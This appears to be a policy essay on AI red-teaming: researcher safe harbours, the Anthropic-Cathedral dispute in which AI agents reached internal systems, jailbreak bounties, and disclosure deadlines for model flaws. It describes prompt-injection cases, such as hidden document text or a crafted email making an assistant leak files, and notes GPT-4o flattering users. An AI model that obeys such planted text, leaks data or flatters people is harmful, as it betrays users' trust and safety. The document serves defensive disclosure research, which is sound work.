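Anyone who looks for harmful output from a hosted model usually has to break the terms of service, because the terms forbid producing it. In *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming*, Longpre, Kapoor and colleagues (2024) reported that, to their knowledge, OpenAI, Anthropic, Inflection and Midjourney had each suspended accounts during research in the public interest. Without warning or explanation, Midjourney repeatedly suspended an artist who was investigating whether its image generator plagiarised other people's pictures.

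These accounts come from the researchers and their colleagues, so we can't tell from them how common suspensions were. They also leave out people who were too worried to start such research. Suspended researchers lose access they need for other work, and that prospect may be enough to make careful people choose a safer subject. Longpre and colleagues also feared lawsuits under American laws on hacking and on breaking digital locks, though the US Copyright Office's later reading of the digital locks law has reduced that risk.

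Longpre and colleagues asked developers to offer two safe harbours. Under the legal one, the developer would promise not to sue people who test in good faith and follow its disclosure rules, treat their research as authorised under the hacking law, and waive any terms of service that forbade it. Under the technical one, it would make all reasonable efforts not to penalise these people's accounts, offer an appeal, and reinstate anyone it had suspended by mistake. In return, testers would report flaws promptly, respect people's privacy, and keep the details secret for an agreed period.

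One objection is that criminals would pose as researchers. The legal promise handles this fairly well, because it protects only those who followed the rules, and a court can examine their conduct afterwards. Protecting researchers' accounts is harder, because a monitoring system has to react at once to a request for help with a nerve agent, and a researcher's request may be identical to a criminal's. Longpre and colleagues therefore suggested that universities or nonprofits could vet researchers in advance, or that developers could run a transparent appeals process. For the most dangerous subjects, vetting seems better, since an appeal helps only after the researcher has lost the account. Vetting could shut out people without the right connections, though, which was one of the complaints about developers' own access programmes.

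A safe harbour binds only the developer that offers it, so it can't prevent a prosecution. In some places, generating certain images is a crime, even to test a safeguard.

In response to a draft of the proposal, OpenAI extended its safe harbour to research on model vulnerabilities and academic research on model safety. By August 2025, according to Piao and colleagues, 67% of the policies that mentioned AI flaws had a safe-harbour clause, compared with 18% of those that didn't.

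Such a clause may still not protect people who test models. In its February 2025 policy, Anthropic promised not to take legal action against people who follow its rules, but those rules exclude "red-teaming, adversarial testing of our models". People invited to report jailbreaks to the separate address therefore have no clear promise that Anthropic won't take legal action over how they found them. Anthropic also reserved the right to decide alone whether somebody had acted in good faith. Longpre and colleagues had called removing that kind of discretion the most important condition of a legal safe harbour.

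Evaluators can put some pressure on developers to offer better terms. Transluce may publish without advance notice if a developer has no reasonable disclosure policy with a safe harbour, or has a record of retaliating against researchers. People who test open weights on their own computers at least do not risk losing an account.

### Anthropic and Cathedral

In October 2026, Anthropic and a security start-up called Cathedral disagreed about the rules for testing. Cathedral's AI agents had got into some of Anthropic's business systems in less than 12 hours through flaws in other companies' software. Chowdhary gives both sides' accounts in *AI Agents Reached Anthropic Systems in Under 12 Hours* (2026). Cathedral said its agents had reached meeting transcripts, details of salaries and job offers, and internal messages about advanced models. Anthropic confirmed the agents had entered a limited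 set of sales, personnel and IT systems, but said they had not reached customers' conversations, source code or model weights.

Anthropic said its monitoring had flagged some of the activity before Cathedral reported it, and that it cut off access the same day. It also said Cathedral had turned to the outside software only after spending days trying to break into Anthropic's own (Tangermann, *Elon Musk-Linked Startup Says Its AI Agents Hacked Anthropic in Just Hours*, 2026). The fullest account is 金融界's *前DOGE成员创办的AI初创公司称不到12小时攻破Anthropic内部系统* (2026), a Chinese report based on the *Washington Post*'s coverage. According to it, Anthropic accused Cathedral of exaggerating the implications for national security, not fully following the bug bounty's rules and not truthfully disclosing everything it had done. Cathedral replied that it had kept its access to data to an absolute minimum.

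Both could be partly right, since a tester can find something important and still break the rules. Alex Stamos, security chief at the AI company Cognition, reviewed Cathedral's draft report for the *Post* and thought that the researchers had found a major problem and that Anthropic could have managed its suppliers better. Chowdhary describes the test as part of a vulnerability disclosure programme, not a bug bounty, so the published accounts don't make clear which rules applied.

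Anthropic's policy of February 2025, which may have changed by the time of the test, shows where such disputes arise. It excludes systems that another company owns, operates or controls, even when they sit under an Anthropic web address. The exclusion makes legal sense because Anthropic can't give permission to attack another company's software. But an attacker won't respect it, and in this case the way in was through an excluded system. A company that wants its suppliers tested needs to get their agreement beforehand and list the systems covered. Cathedral notified the suppliers afterwards, and Anthropic disabled the affected software until they had confirmed a fix.

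The policy also limits testers to the "minimum" exploitation needed to prove that a flaw exists, and forbids them to read data they come across. The minimum is hard to judge when a tester wants to show how serious a flaw is. Opening one salary record is enough to prove that the records are exposed, but a tester might also open the message archive to show how far an intruder could get, which would expose more people's data. Rules could instead set a fixed limit, such as one record from each system, after which the tester must stop and ask.

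Limits of this kind matter more when AI agents do the testing, because an agent can open many files before anyone notices. The rules should also require the tester to keep a complete log of the agents' actions and submit it with the report. The company could then compare the log with its own records, which would make an accusation of incomplete disclosure fairly easy to check. If the tester and the company still disagreed, a coordinator or an arbitrator would be a more credible judge of good faith than the company whose systems the tester had entered.

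### Bounties for breaking safeguards

Few bug bounties pay for jailbreaks, but some developers have run special ones for universal jailbreaks, which work across many forbidden requests. These bounties usually cover a single subject, such as biological or chemical weapons, and define success in advance as getting the model to answer a fixed set of questions.

In February 2025 Anthropic invited the public to spend a week trying to get past a prototype safeguard on eight questions about chemical weapons. It reported that 339 people took part and spent an estimated 3,700 hours on it. Four of them got through all eight questions, one with a universal jailbreak, and Anthropic paid a total of $55,000. That is about $15 per hour of effort, far less than a professional tester would charge, although most participants received nothing. An earlier private bounty on a stricter prototype had produced no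 universal jailbreak in about 3,000 hours, but that version refused too many harmless requests to be practical.

Later in 2025 Anthropic offered up to $25,000 for a universal jailbreak of its improved safeguards. OpenAI offered the same amount to the first person who could get GPT-5 to answer ten questions about biological and chemical dangers using a single method. A prize for the first complete success is simple to judge, but it gives testers a reason to withhold a partial success until they can finish the job, even though the developer would prefer to hear about it sooner.

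Ordinary bounty programmes treat AI flaws much like any others. The survey by Piao and colleagues included 33 bounties with public prices for AI flaws. Twenty paid the same rates as for other flaws, nine generally paid more and four paid less. None paid more for an AI flaw than for the most serious traditional flaw.

Paying for jailbreaks makes most sense for hosted models, since people can remove an open-weight model's safeguards by fine-tuning. When OpenAI released the two gpt-oss models in August 2025, it accordingly ran a broader public contest, with $500,000 in prizes for finding previously unreported harmful behaviours in the smaller model. Developers can use the findings to improve later models and to warn people who use this one.

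## When to publish a flaw and what to do about copies already released

Someone who has reported a flaw still has to decide when to make it public. Much of the software industry has adopted a deadline, after which the finder publishes the flaw whether or not a fix exists.

A publication deadline makes sense if the prospect of publicity speeds up repairs, and if a short period of secrecy hinders attackers more than it endangers users. Researchers have tested both assumptions on ordinary software.

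### How publication affected repairs and attacks

In *An Empirical Analysis of Software Vendors' Patch Release Behavior*, Arora, Krishnan and colleagues (2010) found that publishing a flaw made a company about two and a half times as likely to release a patch at any given moment. Such comparisons are difficult because people tend to report the most dangerous flaws privately and companies tend to fix those first.

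*Does public disclosure of vulnerabilities improve vendor response?* (2016), a post on the software blog Shape of Code, reanalysed data that the team had released on flaws from 2001 to 2003. In the unadjusted data, companies took longer to patch published flaws than privately reported ones. After adjusting for severity and other differences, the post concluded that private reporting delayed patches by 35%, or by 63% in a revised model. But the first model fitted the data poorly, and its output seems to show the opposite. The model estimates the rate at which patches appear, so its positive coefficient for private reporting should mean faster patches. Publicity probably speeds up repairs, but the size of the effect is uncertain.

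Arora, Nandkumar and Telang (2006), in *Does information security attack frequency increase with vulnerability disclosure?*, studied attackers by analysing traffic to 14 honeypots, decoy computers that nobody has a legitimate reason to contact. The traffic came from nine periods of about a week each between November 2002 and December 2003. The researchers picked 328 flaws at random and counted attempts to exploit each one at different stages.

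| Event | Change in attacks per computer per day | Standard error |
|---|---|---|
| Somebody publishes a secret flaw without a patch | +0.74 | 0.33 |
| The company patches a flaw that is already public | −0.48 | 0.24 |
| A secret flaw and its patch come out together | +0.25 | 0.20 |

On these figures, publishing a flaw together with its patch is safer than publishing it alone, which is the main argument for an embargo. But the figures are not robust, because only 44 of the 328 flaws attracted any attacks, and in one of the team's regressions on the same data, patched flaws drew more attacks than published flaws without a patch.

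A patch can attract attacks because it shows attackers what the flaw was. The first attack came an average of 16 days after a flaw was published if there was a patch, and 40 days if there wasn't. Attackers also exploited some flaws before anyone had published them, so secrecy did not always prevent attacks.

Mitra and Ransbotham (2015), in *Information Disclosure and the Diffusion of Information Security Attacks*, compared attacks on flaws that the finder had published immediately with attacks on flaws that the finder had first reported privately. They used 2.4 billion alerts from intrusion detection systems at 960 firms, as they explain in LSE Business Review. Attacks on the immediately published flaws started sooner and spread to more firms, but also ended sooner, probably because firms protected themselves faster. The total number of attacks was about the same for both groups.

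This doesn't make the two approaches equally safe, because an alert records an attempt rather than a successful break-in, and an early attempt is more likely to reach an unprotected firm. Mitra and Ransbotham also found that immediate publication had a larger effect when people were reporting many other flaws, presumably because security staff were already busy. This matters more now that AI has greatly increased the number of reports.

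### Project Zero's deadlines

Google's Project Zero, a team that looks for flaws in widely used software, has the best-known record of enforcing a deadline, giving companies 90 days to fix a flaw before it publishes the details. Its researchers had previously let companies decide when to publish for more than a decade. Many fixes took over six months in that period and some never came, according to Project Zero (2019). By July 2025, the latest date its figures cover, the team had published 95 of 2,131 flaws under the deadline before users could get a patch. Companies had fixed the other 95.5% in time, counting short extensions.

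Schoen (2022) reports that of 346 Project Zero findings that companies fixed from 2019 to 2021, 294 were fixed within 90 days and another 34 within a 14-day grace period. The average time to a fix fell from 67 days in 2019 to 52 in 2021. The deadline was in force throughout, so the fall doesn't measure its effect. Schoen also notes that changes in the team's choice of targets could have shifted the figures. Companies may treat Project Zero's reports unusually well because they trust the team and know that it will publish.

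The strongest evidence for the deadline is therefore the contrast with the earlier decade, but that contrast has no comparison group. Companies may have become faster for other reasons, such as automatic updates. Still, a company that took six months to fix a flaw under the old approach and less than 90 days under the new one could have worked faster before.

Project Zero also argues that publishing the few unfixed flaws barely helps attackers in the short term, because each flaw is usually only one part of a working attack, and anyone skilled enough to build the rest could probably find another flaw. The argument is plausible for browsers and phones, where an attacker often needs to combine several flaws. It applies less well to a jailbreak, which may work as soon as someone pastes it into a chat window.

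### Shorter embargoes in 2026 and 2027

In *Policy and Disclosure*, Silvanovich (2026) announced on 13 November that Project Zero would shorten its disclosure deadline to 60 days in February 2027 and 30 days in January 2028. The team is doing this because AI lets attackers find flaws faster and makes it more likely that several people will find the same one. It also abolished the extra 30 days it gave users to install a patch, because attackers can now work out a flaw from its patch almost immediately.

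A rough calculation shows why rediscovery matters. Suppose the chance that an attacker independently finds a secret flaw is 0.2% a day. Over 90 days, the attacker has a 16% chance of finding it. If better tools raise the daily chance to 2%, the 90-day figure is 84%, and even a 30-day embargo leaves a 45% chance. (These rates are invented, since nobody can observe every attacker's discoveries.)

Companies that receive many of Project Zero's reports objected that shortening the deadline abruptly would expose users while repairs were still under way. They also feared that staff would put these reports ahead of more serious ones, or that companies would give up on deadlines they couldn't meet. Project Zero therefore shortened the deadline in stages.

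Anthropic's *Updating our coordinated vulnerability disclosure policy timelines* (2026) followed three days later. From January 2027, the company will allow 30 days for high- and critical-severity flaws and 45 days for others, instead of 90. The policy covers flaws that Anthropic finds in other people's software, not flaws that others find in Claude.

The two policies differ on whether a flaw's severity should change the deadline. Silvanovich argues that it shouldn't, because severity affects how much harm a flaw can do but not how likely attackers are to find it. Anthropic gives companies less time to fix the worst flaws, which makes sense if a shorter deadline gets those repaired first. It still waits 30 days after a patch before publishing full technical details.

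Anthropic disclosed that it had not published some of its reports of serious flaws by the old 90-day limit, and it gave the maintainers of the affected software another 30 days. A finder that often extends its deadlines puts less pressure on the next company to meet them.

### Which assumptions hold for models

Publicizing a flaw should put pressure on browser and chatbot makers alike to fix it. Whether the fix then protects anyone depends on the flaw and on who holds the model's weights.

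The developer of a hosted model can fix a flaw for everyone at once, and then has little reason to keep a general account of it secret. The developer still needs to check that no customers are using an older version and that any other company serving the model has made the same fix.

It is harder to know whether the repair worked. A new filter may block the reported wording but miss a paraphrase, and retraining usually makes a failure rarer rather than impossible. Silvanovich describes repeated exchanges with companies over whether an ordinary software flaw was fixed. Under Project Zero's new policy, the answer no longer affects the publication date. A fixed date suits models too, because publication doesn't have to wait for agreement that the flaw is fixed. If a repair cuts a failure rate from 30% to 2%, the developer and the finder could publish both figures instead of arguing for months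 about whether the flaw still exists.

Old copies of an open-weight model keep the flaw until their users install a corrected version. Anyone who fine-tuned the old version may have to repeat the fine-tuning.

Phone makers have a similar problem, which Willis (2025) calls the "upstream patch gap". A chip maker may have a fix ready long before phone makers deliver it to users. Since July 2025, Project Zero has therefore announced each report within about a week, naming the company, the product and the deadline but no technical details.

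An early notice of this kind could help with open-weight models, because the original developer often doesn't know who has built on its work. It also avoids the risks of telling a long list of companies in confidence. Project Zero reports that sharing details under embargo has led to a greater risk of leaks and slower patches.

The comparison with phones doesn't hold when the person running the model is the attacker. People install a phone update to protect themselves, and a company whose AI assistant can be tricked into leaking files has the same reason to install a corrected model. But somebody who wants a model's help with a weapon will keep the version that gives it. A deadline may lead the developer to release a safer version, but it can't make the attacker use it.

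Even in such a case, keeping the method secret may protect other models with the same weakness. It also hinders people who lack the skill to remove the safeguards by fine-tuning, but does little against those who have that skill.

### Deciding what to publish

In October 2026, MLCommons, an industry and academic consortium that develops AI benchmarks, had to decide how much to reveal about jailbreaks it had tested on eight open-weight models. Across the models, 11% of responses to ordinary requests were unsafe, compared with 19% when jailbreaks were used. *MLCommons Jailbreak Benchmark v1.0* (Maple, Yucel and colleagues, 2026) recommends basing such decisions on factors including a weakness's severity, whether it transfers to other models, how easily people could exploit it at scale, whether anyone can patch it, and its possible downstream effects.

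They treated every decision as irreversible and judged the material by the worst harm it could realistically cause, not the typical harm. For each type of harm, they also asked whether attackers lacked information or something else. Secrecy is more useful against a weapon that is hard to design than against one whose ingredients are hard to buy.

MLCommons published an overall result for each model. It also published results for each type of harm and each broad class of attack, pooled across the models. It withheld the attack prompts, the code and the identities of the specific attacks, but keeps them for authorised auditors and researchers. It also withheld each model's results by type of harm, mainly because its automated scorer made too many mistakes to give reliable margins of error.

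Because of that last decision, a company choosing a model for a mental health service can't learn from the published results which of the eight is weakest on suicide and self-harm. The reason for withholding is sound, since an inaccurate ranking could lead the company to choose the wrong model, but the solution is a better scorer. Maple and colleagues plan to publish most of these results once they can give margins of error. For weapons capable of mass harm, they expect to keep publishing only pooled results.

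Some of the secrecy also protects the benchmark, since developers could train their models on published prompts. This is a legitimate reason to withhold the prompts, but it is separate from preventing attacks and doesn't justify hiding a weakness from users.

Transluce's policy generally gives a developer no more than 60 days to repair a security vulnerability in a publicly available system. Transluce and the developer can agree on a longer period if the developer is making a genuine effort. If the flaw may affect other models, Transluce may also tell those models' developers and hosting platforms.

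The exceptions could matter more than the limit. Transluce may withhold dangerous details, and it may also sign agreements with developers that override the policy. An evaluator with privileged access is more likely to find a serious flaw but may be less free to publish it.

Both organisations treat disclosing that a flaw exists separately from publishing instructions for exploiting it. This is usually better than arguing over a single publication date. The table applies this approach to four invented flaws.

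| Flaw | When to warn the public | When to publish the working method |
|---|---|---|
| A model writes drug doses in the wrong units | At once | At once, with examples |
| Hidden text makes a hosted assistant leak files | After the repair, or at the deadline | After a successful retest |
| Hidden text makes an open-weight assistant leak files | When a corrected version or a workaround is ready, or at the deadline | Perhaps never, while many people use the old version |
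| One method gets weapons advice from several models | After telling all the affected developers | Never, except to vetted testers |

If a developer needs two weeks to repair a flaw, a two-week embargo is sensible. But if nobody knows how to repair it, a longer embargo may only postpone the warning, so it is better to ask whether users could act on the information. For example, pharmacists can check the units on a drug list, but the public can do little about a model's knowledge of weapons.

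A flaw shared by many products may justify a longer delay before publication. Project Zero allowed 216 days for Spectre and Meltdown, flaws in the design of computer processors that affected much of the industry. A jailbreak that works on ten companies' models raises the same difficulty, because the first company to announce its repair may expose the other nine. A single coordinator and a shared publication date would help, but the slowest company shouldn't be able to postpone that date indefinitely.

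### Two illustrative timelines

Suppose a researcher finds that text hidden in a document can make an AI office assistant send confidential files to a stranger. The attack works in 120 of 400 attempts. The researcher reports it to the model's developer and sets a 60-day disclosure deadline. The table gives two invented timelines of how a competent developer might respond, one for a hosted model and one for a model with open weights.

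| Day | Hosted model | Open-weight model |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | The developer receives the report | The developer receives the same report |
| 3 | Staff reproduce the attack and search the logs for earlier victims | Staff reproduce the attack but have no logs to search |
| 5 | The developer turns on a temporary filter for everyone and alerts other companies that serve the model | The developer sends the filter in confidence to hosting platforms and the downstream developers it knows |
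| 7 | No public notice is needed yet | The developer announces that version 1.0 has a security flaw, without details |
| 21 | A retrained model resists 300 new attacks of the same kind | A retrained model resists the same 300 attacks, and a few downstream developers try it in their products |
| 28 | The developer moves all users to the new model | The developer releases version 1.1, the filter, an advisory and revised model cards for both versions |
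| 35 | The developer publishes an advisory and a revised model card, and the researcher publishes the method | Hosting sites put a warning on version 1.0, and the developer contacts the makers of popular adapted versions |
| 60 | The developer reports whether the attack has reappeared | The researcher publishes the findings but withholds the working text |

The hosted model's users are much safer by day 5, and the developer can notify the customers whose files have leaked. The week between the full repair and publication lets the developer watch for new forms of the attack. The developer could publish sooner if it were confident in the repair.

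For the open-weight model, the repair only starts on day 28. Suppose 5% of the remaining users of version 1.0 switch each week. About 21% will have switched by day 60, and waiting another 30 days would raise that to 37%. Half the users would still have the old version more than three months after the release. No embargo of reasonable length would protect most of them, so the developer should put its effort into the filter and the warnings.

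The filter helps because people can install it without replacing the model. A company that has spent months fine-tuning version 1.0 may refuse to start again, but might add a program that checks documents for hidden text. The advisory should therefore describe both options and explain how to test whether an adapted version still has the flaw. It should also give the date support for version 1.0 ends, if the developer has set one.

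Deleting version 1.0 from the hosting site would prevent some new downloads, but also make it harder for researchers to study the flaw and for users to learn which version they have. For a flaw like this, it seems better to keep version 1.0 available with a prominent warning and make version 1.1 the default download. Deletion makes more sense when the flaw mainly helps attackers, although others may already have copied the file elsewhere.

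Both timelines would change if attackers started using the flaw on day 10. Project Zero and Anthropic allow only seven days when attackers are already exploiting a software flaw. The host could switch off the assistant's ability to send files while it repaired the flaw. The developer of the open-weight model would have to publish the filter and the advisory immediately, even without a corrected version, because publishing them would be the only way to reach users it didn't know.

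If the developer never replied, the researcher could turn to a coordinator, as Anthropic does under its new policy after 15 days of silence. For an open-weight model, the researcher could also report the flaw directly to the platforms that serve it, which can install a filter without the developer's help.

### Repairs in 2025 and 2026

Hosted models provide the clearest examples of quick repairs. On 25 April 2025, OpenAI updated GPT-4o, then the model behind ChatGPT, and users soon complained that it flattered them and endorsed bad ideas. OpenAI changed the model's standing instructions two days later and began restoring the previous version on 28 April. There was no embargo, and none would have helped, because users could already see the flaw. Because OpenAI hosted the model, it could return everyone to a better-behaved version at once.

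OpenAI took one business day to fix the security holes that US government testers found in ChatGPT Agent in July 2025. In June 2026, after critics objected publicly, Anthropic took two days to replace the Fable 5 safeguard that had made the model less helpful to some researchers without telling them. Users did not have to do anything to get the change.

A host can also be slow to fix a flaw. In January 2025, the security company Aim Security told Microsoft that a specially written email could make Microsoft 365 Copilot, an AI office assistant, leak a user's data. Microsoft fixed the flaw on its own servers in May, and the details became public on 11 June. Microsoft said no customers were affected, so the long embargo seems to have done no harm. But a 90-day deadline would have expired before the fix, and customers would have been exposed if an attacker had found the flaw in the meantime.

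OpenAI's work with the UK's AI Security Institute between May and August 2025 made universal jailbreaks harder but didn't eliminate them. Many of the flaws that Alt Security reported in products built around the Model Context Protocol were also still unfixed in late November 2026. Those flaws were in software that connects models to other systems, so the companies could repair them like other software flaws, without retraining anything.

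DeepSeek's R1 shows that a weakness can persist in an open-weight model. In January 2025, soon after its release, researchers from Cisco and the University of Pennsylvania reported that a jailbreaking method worked on all 50 harmful requests they tried. DeepSeek released an updated R1 in May. That September, the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation reported that the updated model complied with 94% of overtly malicious requests when testers used a common jailbreak, compared with 8% for the American models tested.

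The two tests used different requests and methods, so the change from 100% to 94% doesn't measure an improvement. But the 94% result does show that eight months of publicity had not led to an effective repair. Even if the May version had been much safer, people could have kept using the January one.

### How far the software evidence applies

These cases show developers changing their products, but none includes a count of harm before and after the repair. OpenAI's return to the older GPT-4o presumably spared some people bad advice, but nobody has published a figure. Microsoft reported no victims, so its repair may have prevented harm but couldn't have lowered the reported count.

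The case for deadlines on model flaws therefore rests mostly on an analogy with software. The analogy is fairly good for security flaws in hosted models, because a deadline works by putting pressure on a company, and a host can release a fix faster than most software companies can. The analogy is much weaker for open-weight models, and weakest for flaws that help the person running the model to harm others.

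Even the software studies measured patching speed and attempted attacks, not stolen money or data. The honeypot attack figures also date from a time when attackers took an average of 16 days to exploit a patch. If Silvanovich is right that they now need almost no time, the estimates of how publication affects attacks may no longer hold for software either.

Companies that host models could produce better evidence by counting attempts to exploit a flaw before and after its publication, much as Mitra and Ransbotham did with alerts from 960 firms, and recording how many succeeded. If several companies agreed to vary the embargo at random for less dangerous flaws, researchers could compare 30-day embargoes with 60-day ones. Nobody has the logs needed for such a study of open-weight models run on private computers.
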